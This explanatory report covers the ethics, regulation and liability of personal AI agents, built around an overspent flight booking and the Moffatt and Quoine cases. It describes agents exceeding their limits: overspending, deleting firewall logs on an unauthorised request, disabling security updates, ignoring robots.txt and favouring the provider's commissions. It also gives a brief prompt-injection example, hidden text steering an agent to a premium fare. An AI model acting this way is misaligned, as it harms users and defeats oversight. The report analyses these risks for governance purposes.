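# AI Agents That Act for Their Users: Ethics Principles, Regulation and Liability Around the World

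## What these agents do, who stands behind them and which kinds of rules apply

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A personal agent is an AI agent that a company offers to individuals to act on their behalf. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, can send emails, fill out forms and book travel, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

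Legislators wrote few laws with AI agents in mind. When an agent makes a mistake, who must put it right depends mostly on older rules about payments, consumer protection, personal data, contracts and negligence, along with a few newer AI statutes. The mix differs from country to country.

There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a working group of lawyers, academics and officials convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) identified the features that matter for liability: the software works with little human intervention, chooses its own steps towards a goal, and can change things in the world.

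### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a flight to Chicago next Friday for under $300. The chatbot replies with text that may list good flights or invent one, but the user still has to open the airline's website, check the price and enter a card number. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that this limits the harm a text-only system can do, because a person has to interpret the output and act on it.

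An agent can go beyond a chatbot's answer and book the flight itself. The AI model inside it breaks the request into smaller jobs: finding flights on the requested date, comparing them, choosing one, entering the passenger's details and paying. The model calls a search tool, receives the results as new input, picks a flight and opens the airline's page in a browser. It then receives a screenshot of the page and outputs an instruction, such as to click at a certain point on the screen, and separate software performs the click. The next screenshot shows the result, and the model chooses its next action. In this way the agent fills in the passenger's name from stored information, ticks the box that accepts the fare conditions, submits the card details and sends the user a confirmation.

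*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), distinguishes agents from assistants by this loop of planning and acting. The DRCF brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Many assistants also look things up online, so doing that does not make software an agent.

In a second version of the case, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900, although the user had clearly stated the $300 limit. The user had given the agent the card to book the flight and did not see the price before the payment went through. Nobody stole the card or broke into the account. The airline received an ordinary booking and did not know about the limit.

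An agent can overspend in ordinary circumstances. If the cheap seats sell out while it is making a booking, the model might give the travel date more weight than the price. A limit written into the request may not prevent this, because it is only an instruction to a model whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A $300 cap on the card is enforced by ordinary code and would block a larger payment whatever the model did. Most agents combine a model with ordinary code, so it matters a good deal which of the two enforces the limit. Speed makes the problem worse. The DRCF describes how an agent can compare products, accept terms and pay almost at once, so the user never decides separately whether to accept the "no refunds" condition.

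### Five levels of autonomy

How much an agent does alone varies widely between products. The DRCF uses a scale with five levels, which the flight errand can illustrate:

1. A **tool** does only what the user asks in the moment. It could put the airline's fare rules into plain English.
2. An **assistant** plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes what to do next. It would find the flight and leave the "buy" button to the user.
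3. An **operator** handles a bounded task from start to finish once the user authorises it. It would book and pay, then report back.
4. A **collaborator** starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, though it needs a person's approval for high-impact decisions. It might notice a wedding in the user's calendar, find flights unasked, and stop for permission before paying.
5. An **autonomous actor** makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and a kill switch.

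Buying the $900 ticket requires at least an operator-level agent. But the risk to the user's money does not simply rise with the agent's level. A collaborator that reliably stops for approval before large payments is safer here than an operator that never does, so the position of the approval step matters more than the level. Approval steps can also fail if users lose focus and click "yes" to everything, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) ask in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* how designers can prevent this.

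The DRCF cites that paper for its scale, but the two scales are easy to confuse because they use "operator" differently. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises their "operator" level, the lowest level of autonomy, as one where a person directs all of the agent's actions. In the DRCF's scale, the operator is software that works through a task by itself.

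In March 2026 the DRCF classed most products as assistants or operators and described collaborators as still mostly theoretical. That description already seems dated, because Meta advertises that Muse "advances the work on its own" once a person shares a goal, which sounds a lot like a collaborator.

### The parties in the chain

An agent usually involves several companies. IMDA's working group listed them and what each can and cannot control. The table below applies a shortened version of the list to the flight.

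| Party | Part in the errand | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the AI model that chose the $900 fare | Training data, safety tests, built-in limits on the model's behaviour | What users ask for; how other companies adapt the model |
| Tool supplier | Wrote the browser software that performs the clicks | The tool's code, security and access rules | When the agent calls the tool, and for what |
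| Provider | Built the agent and offers it to the user | Choice of model and tools, standing instructions, approval steps | What the user asks for and how far the user relies on the result |
| Deployer | None here; an airline with its own customer-service agent would be one | Which data and permissions the agent gets, staff oversight | Design flaws in a system it bought |
| User | Asked for the flight | The request, access to the card, any approval the agent seeks | Design flaws, tool outages |
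| Third party | The airline that sold the ticket | Very little; it can dispute the outcome or claim a remedy | The companies' decisions about the agent |

One company can hold several of these roles. Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that the companies that pioneered language models now build agents themselves; OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025. The terms for these roles differ between legal systems. The EU's AI Act also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", but it does not count someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer, so the person booking the flight is just a user.

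The parties in this chain with more control over the software know less about the task. The model developer has the most influence over how the model behaves but is the least likely to know that someone will use it to buy a ticket to Chicago, while the user knows exactly what the task is but can change almost nothing in the software. The DRCF refers to a "many hands problem", in which accountability is spread over so many companies that each has some part in the error and none is clearly responsible for it.

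### The layers of rules

The weakest rules are ethics principles, which governments, international bodies and companies publish to describe how AI ought to behave. Examples include transparency and human oversight. These principles are not binding on their own, but they can influence later laws and what courts consider reasonable conduct.

AI-specific statutes are legally binding. The best-known example is the AI Act, which gives companies duties based on their roles in making and using AI systems.

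Sector rules apply because of the business a company is in, whether or not it uses AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, has no special requirements for AI agents in its rulebook. A firm whose agent makes payments or gives financial advice has to meet the existing requirements, including the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published in November, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer such agents.

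Consumer law and data protection law apply in every sector. Consumer law forbids misleading claims and unfair contract terms. Data protection law governs what a company may do with personal information, which in the flight errand includes the passenger's identity details and travel plans.

These layers can overlap in a single agent. The DRCF gives the example of a retailer whose AI agent recommends products, arranges deliveries and issues refunds. The agent's use of purchase histories concerns the data protection regulator. Offering store credit could involve the FCA, and making refunds hard to get could involve the competition and consumer authority. If the agent also searches several other websites, it could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would then have to assess the risk of illegal content. The DRCF's four member regulators hold that an agent's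 autonomy does not reduce a company's responsibility for obeying the law. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (October 2026) deals specifically with personal agents.

Even so, a regulator's fine normally goes to the state, so a user who has lost at least $600 will often have to rely on private law, under which one person can claim money from another.

A **contract** is a set of rules that people choose for themselves and a court will enforce. The flight errand involves the terms of use between the user and the provider, the ticket, and usually a licence between the provider and the model developer. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, which lawyers call privity. So neither the user nor the airline can rely on promises that the model developer made to the provider. Contracts also favour whoever drafts them, and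 members of IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with all the risk.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and it can apply between people who have no contract with each other. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. A provider looks careless if it never tested whether its agent respects price limits, but much less so if it tested thoroughly and built in an approval step that the user then switched off. The claimant generally has to show that the type of loss was foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about. Overspending by a shopping agent is highly foreseeable. Proof is harder, because the wording of the request, the model's training and the provider's code may all have contributed,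 and the companies hold most of the evidence.

**Strict liability** means liability without proof that anyone was careless. Legislatures reserve it for particular situations, especially injuries and damage from defective products, and countries differ more visibly on it than on any other part of private law. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. The EU's new rules will cover defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

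The fullest recent account of how these doctrines apply to AI concerns English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on the subject on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The panel expects contract to settle most disputes and negligence to be the main route where no contract helps, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It found that strict product liability typically applies only to AI inside a physical product, which excludes most agents. The panel also considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability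 for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The statement binds no court, and judges have decided few such cases so far.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal "agent"

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before software companies adopted it. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent or a company's buyer. Agency arises when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and care.

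An agent's authority determines what it may do. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions and whatever they reasonably imply. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), ostensible authority comes from the principal's words or conduct towards a third party who reasonably relies on them. It can bind a principal to a deal they never approved, which protects sellers who cannot know an agent's private instructions.

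These rules are fairly easy to apply to the overspent ticket when the agent is human. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant who paid $900 when the limit was $300 would owe $600.

An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot consent to act for someone, take on a duty, own money or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the booking is legally closer to something the user did with a tool than to something an assistant did for the user. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating what software did as the act of a particular person or company. Attributing the booking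 to the user gives the airline certainty but can be hard on the user, although who finally bears the $900 cost also depends on payment law.

Some scholars want to change this. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* qualifies its position with the words "at present", and cites writers who think agency law suits software with real discretion because it already deals with agents who depart from their instructions. Others propose giving AI agents limited legal personhood, or a "legal actor" status that carries duties but not full personhood. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys both ideas and objects that this debate relies on common-law thinking and leaves out civil-law and other traditions.

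The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, makes the best argument against extending agency law to software. A principal is not responsible for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If software counted as a legal agent, a user or company could say that it had exceeded its authority, and responsibility would pass to a program with no assets. Riedl and Desai more modestly use agency law as a source of design standards. If a software agent picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because its provider has a deal with the seller, the same conduct by a human agent would breach the duty of loyalty. They think providers should build software to meet that standard even if it is not a legal agent.

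An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, meaning that it is liable without being at fault itself, but only because the employee is also liable. An AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable, and the UK panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for one. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another important basis for liability that the panel identified. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, remain with whoever owes them, however they arrange the work. If AI causes the harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it took all reasonable care in choosing the software.

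## What the international ethics principles ask of an agent

Governments agreed on ethics principles for AI before agents could do tasks such as booking flights. The three most influential international instruments set out similar principles but differ in legal force.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Some non-members, such as Brazil, also adhere to them. The Principles are a recommendation, which governments commit to politically but courts don't enforce. Their definition of an AI system has had more legal effect, because the EU's AI Act follows it closely. The definition covers machine-based systems, such as a flight-booking agent, that infer from their input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

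UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states at the time. It is not binding either, but it deals more directly with delegation. It allows people to cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, as long as the decision to do so remains theirs. It also advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, which some scholars have proposed for agents. Specialised bodies have added principles for their own fields, as the World Health Organization did with its guidance on AI in health.

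The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. According to the Council, its Framework Convention on AI will take effect roughly three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty still needs four more ratifications, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not one.

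Even once it is in force, the Convention might change little for a private company's booking agent. It covers public authorities directly but lets each party choose between applying its principles to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has said it will apply the principles to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, which already binds companies there.

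All three texts address AI in general, but in February 2026 the OECD published a working paper on agents by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto. According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the paper distinguishes single AI agents from "agentic AI", in which several agents divide up a task and work on it over longer periods. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026) describes the paper's four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the system only recommends. At the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth it acts with no human involvement. The third level is poorly suited to buying a non-refundable ticket, because the payment may go through before the user notices it.

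### Six principles and one flight

The instruments group their principles differently, but six demands recur. The case of the agent that bought a $900 ticket despite a $300 limit shows what each would mean in practice.

Transparency mostly falls to the provider. Before the user hands over a card, the provider should explain what the agent may do without asking, and afterwards should show what the agent bought and why it picked that fare. It is less clear whether the airline should be told that it is dealing with an agent. The Convention calls for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, which makes sense if the agent phones the airline's service desk, but there is no person to tell when the agent uses a booking page.

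For human oversight to work, the provider has to build a way to approve, watch, stop or reverse the agent's actions, and the user has to use it attentively. For this ticket, only approval before payment would have saved the money.

Under the OECD Principles, each party's accountability depends on its role and requires records that let someone trace what happened. The provider should therefore keep a record of the user's request, the price on the screen and the time of payment. Without it, the user may struggle to prove that they mentioned $300.

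For safety, the provider should test whether the agent overspends when cheap seats sell out, and enforce the spending limit in ordinary code. It also has to defend against prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For example, a travel website could contain invisible text with an instruction to choose the premium fare. The model developer and the tool supplier share this responsibility, since the weakness may be in the model or in the browser software.

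Privacy limits what the agent collects and passes on. The agent needs the passenger's name and date of birth, but it does not need to read a whole inbox to find them.

Fairness is the hardest principle for a user to check. An agent might find more expensive flights for people who write in imperfect English, and no single user could tell because each sees only their own result. The provider can compare thousands of bookings, so the duty to look for such patterns has to fall on the provider or a regulator.

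The demands of accountability and privacy can conflict. A complete record helps accountability, but screenshots of a booking contain personal details that the provider would have to delete under privacy rules. The provider could mostly meet both demands by recording the price, the spending limit and the user's approval, and deleting the screenshots after a short time.

The conflict between oversight and delegation is harder to settle. An agent that asks before every search, form field and click saves the user little or no work in booking a flight, but one that never asks leaves the user no control over the purchase. The usual answer is to ask only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. The agent can then search without approval but must ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. The user could also set a spending limit in advance, so that the agent pays up to $300 and asks about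 anything above it.

Organisations seem to be adopting a similar approach. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None had given agents unrestricted autonomy, as Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) report in *Putting agentic AI systems to work*. Many let agents work alone up to set checkpoints. Organisations mostly used agents for tasks where people could check the results and errors were limited or reversible. They have staff to do this checking, whereas a person using an agent to book a flight has to do it alone.

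### The responsibility gap

Accountability assumes that somebody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this assumption in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known it might happen. Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm without anyone meeting these conditions, because neither their makers nor their operators can predict what the machines will do. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame.

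Suppose everyone in the flight errand behaved well. The user stated the limit clearly, the provider tested the agent on thousands of bookings, and the model developer published honest warnings. Nobody chose to buy a $900 ticket or foresaw that this agent would buy one that afternoon.

One reply is that this describes the event too narrowly. As in negligence, it is enough that people could foresee overspending in general. For example, if testing shows that the agent breaks a price limit once in 10,000 bookings, a provider that expects a million bookings knows that about 100 users will overpay, though not which ones. The people who then decide to release the agent have the relevant information.

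That does not prove the decision was wrong. An error rate of one in 10,000 may be better than most human assistants manage, and the provider may have had no reasonable way to lower it. A second reply is that the provider can owe a refund without being to blame, as already happens elsewhere under strict liability and insurance. This seems the most useful reply for a lost $600, but it leaves out some of what people want from responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats blame, moral accountability, public accountability, and the duty to prevent future harm as separate problems. An automatic refund repays the user but does not require anyone to explain the failure or fix it.

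Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ordinary ways of holding someone responsible are varied enough to cope with new technology. This is plausible when one company sells a booking agent, but less so when an agent is assembled from several companies' products and each company can truthfully say that it controlled only a part.

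Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. An approval button can put the user in this position. A user who has tapped "yes" twenty times may tap it again when the twenty-first screen shows $900 in small type, and the record will then show that the user approved the purchase. Approval should therefore shift responsibility only if the screen made the price and the broken limit obvious.

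In practice, a lack of evidence may cause more trouble than the lack of a responsible party. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, describes a system in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and execute, and together wrongly approve a payment. Their scattered logs make it difficult to establish which component or design choice caused the error. Someone may well have been careless, but the person who lost money cannot show who it was. Singapore's IMDA framework for agents likewise warns that autonomy may complicate the usual ways of assigning responsibility.

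### Whom the agent should serve

An agent can also stay within every limit and still serve someone other than its user, as in Riedl and Desai's example of a provider that has a deal with the seller. A $300 cap doesn't stop the agent from booking a $290 seat instead of a $240 one to earn its provider a commission, and the user will probably be pleased with the result.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, argues that policymakers must decide whether agents have to put users' interests first or may serve the companies that deploy them. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece, draws on the duties that agency law places on estate agents, lawyers and financial advisers. It mentions a viral video in which a user asks an AI assistant to negotiate for a $5 loaf of bread and ends up with a $400 one. That story is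 better evidence of poor bargaining than of disloyalty. Testing can reveal that an agent is incompetent, but exposing disloyalty requires information about who pays the provider.

The case for letting providers earn commissions is that someone has to pay for the agent, and human travel agents have long worked this way. Agency law allows a human agent to have a conflict of interest if the principal gives informed consent. Disclosing the commission deep in the terms of use hardly meets that standard, but disclosing it beside the fare, along with the cheaper alternative, would come much closer.

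Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its provider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they advise developers to write descriptions in a standard, neutral format. An airline could win more sales by describing its booking tool more attractively, even if the agent's provider is honest.

Complete loyalty to the user would create different problems. An agent could get a fare under $300 by falsely claiming that the passenger is a student, or by holding seats on ten flights before choosing one. An agent should not commit fraud for its user, just as a human assistant may not commit fraud for an employer. Less serious conduct is more disputed. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, says AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for users. It uses this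 comparison to justify ignoring robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell automated visitors which pages not to access.

None of the three international instruments contains a duty of loyalty. It would be reasonable for an agent to put other people's legal rights first, the user's interests second, and the provider's commercial interests last. But a provider that earns its money from sellers has little reason to adopt that order unless the law requires it.

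### Six cybersecurity agencies turn principles into controls

The joint guidance is the most detailed attempt so far by several governments to turn these principles into engineering practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity bodies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The non-binding guidance is for organisations that build or use agents.

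The agencies divide the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the result for too long. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way, for instance by disabling security updates to keep a server running. Structural risks arise when an error spreads between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct what happened.

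In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider wasn't authorised to delete them, but the request worked because the agent had the necessary access and nothing checked who was asking.

The remedies would carry over to the flight errand fairly directly:

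- The agent gets its own verifiable identity and only the permissions the task needs, such as a card that works for one airline purchase up to $300.
- A separate control checks permission at each action, and the agent cannot change its own permissions.
- People can watch and interrupt the work, must approve important decisions, and can reverse actions afterwards where possible.
- In doubtful situations the agent stops and asks.
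- The agent's actions go into a log that the agent itself cannot alter.

The agencies also suggest stricter approval for riskier actions. Several agents would have to agree before a moderate-risk action, and a human would also have to approve a high-risk one. Agreement between agents saves people's time, but it gives less protection if the agents all run on the same model and make the same mistake.

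Overall, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice is hard to reconcile with personal agents, whose main selling point is access to a person's email, calendar and payment card. The agencies were not writing for consumers, but an inbox seems unlikely to be safer at home, where no security team is watching it.

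### How far products meet the principles

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of actual products. It started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met its criteria on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to work with limited oversight, pursue complex goals, change things outside the chat and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. The 30 agents were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

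The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections. The results most relevant to the principles are below.

| Principle | Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
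| Transparency | Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Human oversight | Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Human oversight | Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Accountability | Publishes stable technical identifiers that let websites recognise it | 7 |
| Safety | No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Safety | No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

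Across eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Products that could do the same errand also differed in whether they asked for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked at checkout, while Comet carried on by itself once given a task. A ChatGPT Agent user would have had a chance to see the $900 price before paying, but a Comet user might not have.

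These counts measure what companies document, not what their products do. Some developers of the 25 agents without published safety results have probably run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues make a similar point about the Chinese agents, only one of which had a published safety framework. The counts can also overstate safety, because the researchers did not test the agents and a documented stop button may not work well. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The index leaves out small products and anything released in 2026, including Muse. Even so, a user choosing an agent has to rely on the same public documents, so the missing information is a failure of transparency whatever the companies do in private.

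Companies' own reports give a better picture. In *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Russo and Choi examined submissions to a voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. Of 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. But only eight of the 26 described assessments that cover the agent's tools, data and connected systems as well as the model, even though organisations that volunteer to report are likely to be among the more careful. Testing the model alone would not show whether the finished agent, with a stored card and a live browser, keeps to a $300 limit.

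## Air Canada's chatbot: who answers for what software says and agrees to

Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. Jake Moffatt asked about them on the airline's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on bereavement travel that ruled out claims made after the trip.

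Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, from Vancouver to Toronto and back, for about C$1,640 in total. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small claim mostly in Moffatt's favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

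Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot just part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or got it from a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot to staff would not have helped the airline either, because an employer is normally liable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work.

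Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, the branch of negligence that deals with careless statements. Besides the usual elements, the claimant must prove that the statement was false or misleading and that they reasonably relied on it. Air Canada owed him a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable even though the correct rule was one click away, since the airline could not explain why customers should double-check one part of its site against another. Air Canada also cited its tariff, which contains the contract terms for its flights, but that defence failed because it never produced the relevant part.

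The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, but two addition errors in the decision made them C$20 too low.

In effect, Moffatt got what the chatbot had promised. But the tribunal based its decision on the airline's carelessness, so a more careful company might have won. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. A company that could show thorough testing and a low error rate would have a real defence to a negligence claim. That defence would be much weaker if the customer could prove a contract, because liability for breaking a contract does not usually depend on fault.

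### How much weight the ruling carries

The tribunal works online and decides claims worth up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its rulings do not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, so nobody raised the harder questions, such as whether a warning on the chatbot would have changed the result.

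The decision can still persuade judges elsewhere, and lawyers outside Canada already use it. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* reports that Mary Young, an English solicitor, points to it in an article on misrepresentation by language models. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms takes a similar position, with conditions. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, the statement says an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it expressly or impliedly represents that the output is accurate. The facts in Moffatt would probably meet both conditions, because the chatbot was there to answer customers' questions and the decision mentions no warning.

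The law firm advises organisations to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may be wrong. Such a notice makes relying on the chatbot look less reasonable, but it should not always protect the business. An airline that provides a chatbot to explain its fares, then tells customers not to rely on it, is asking them to double-check its answers, which Rivers said they did not have to do. Some countries, including Singapore and the UK, also limit by statute how far a business can disclaim liability.

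An airline's information chatbot is also much simpler than an agent that acts. Solicitors Journal found no court case directly about agentic AI, but it reads existing common-law decisions as attributing what software does to the person or company that designed, deployed or used it. A California statute goes further and bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

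The chatbot in *Moffatt* only gave advice. An agent connected to the airline's booking system could have granted the refund or sold the ticket. The question would then have been whether the deal was binding even though no human at the airline had seen it. The leading case on such deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned two sets of trading software.

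Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there itself, through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match, so it stopped placing new orders. The list of open offers shrank over the next six days. On 19 April, because so few offers remained, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who were trading with borrowed ether as customers who might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

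The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally worked out prices from the exchange's open orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for roughly 3,093 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

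The judges readily found that the programs had made contracts. They drew on an English case about a car park ticket machine. The owner of such a machine makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The owner does not need to know that a particular customer has arrived.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is wrong about a basic term, such as the price, and the other party actually knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a person knew or should have known, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

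Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges formed the majority. They asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or ought to have known when he wrote the program that only a mistaken party would ever accept its offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had accepted that the fallback price was meant to keep the program running, that Boonen never saw such trades as a real possibility, and that he didn't know of Quoine's fault until afterwards. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

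The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. In a passage that IMDA quotes, he asks whether such a trader could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a gross and unintended error. The trades were made at 250 times the market rate, so a reasonable trader would fairly clearly have seen them as an error.

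The majority considered a similar approach and rejected it as artificial. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, but they had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. That argument is strong for professional traders, who rely on completed trades being final, but weaker for a consumer who has never thought about what it means to give up a last look.

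### Why the programmer test suits language models badly

The majority designed its test for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen could explain the ten-bitcoin price in court because he had written it into the program. With a language-model agent, no one sets the price beforehand. The model produces it during the task and may produce a different one the next time.

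It is also hard to say who the programmer is, because the model developer, the provider and the user all shape what the agent does. Of the three, the user is the most likely to have intended anything about the deal, but did no programming in the ordinary sense.

Suppose an airline's website mistakenly offers a $900 seat for $9, and a traveller's agent buys it while the traveller is asleep. Nobody at the model developer or the provider had that fare in mind either. Under the majority's test, the airline would probably have to honour the ticket, because no human on the buyer's side knew of the mistake. IMDA's working group saw a danger in such reasoning, because whoever controls an agent could disclaim liability by arguing that it behaved unexpectedly.

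Applied here, Mance's question is whether a reasonable buyer would have recognised the $9 fare as an error, which a court can answer regardless of how the software works. The group objects that this makes deals less certain, because the parties learn only afterwards what a court considers commercially reasonable. Budget airlines sometimes sell very cheap seats, so a $9 fare is harder to judge than a price 250 times the market rate.

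One part of the majority's reasoning does carry over to language models. The court took into account anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, had learned by the time of the contract. A traveller could not plead ignorance after telling an agent to look for pricing errors, or after noticing that it keeps buying mispriced tickets and leaving it running to collect more. This evidence about a person is easier to use than evidence about the model. Agents can explain their choices in plain language, but IMDA's paper warns that those explanations may not reflect how the model reached its output.

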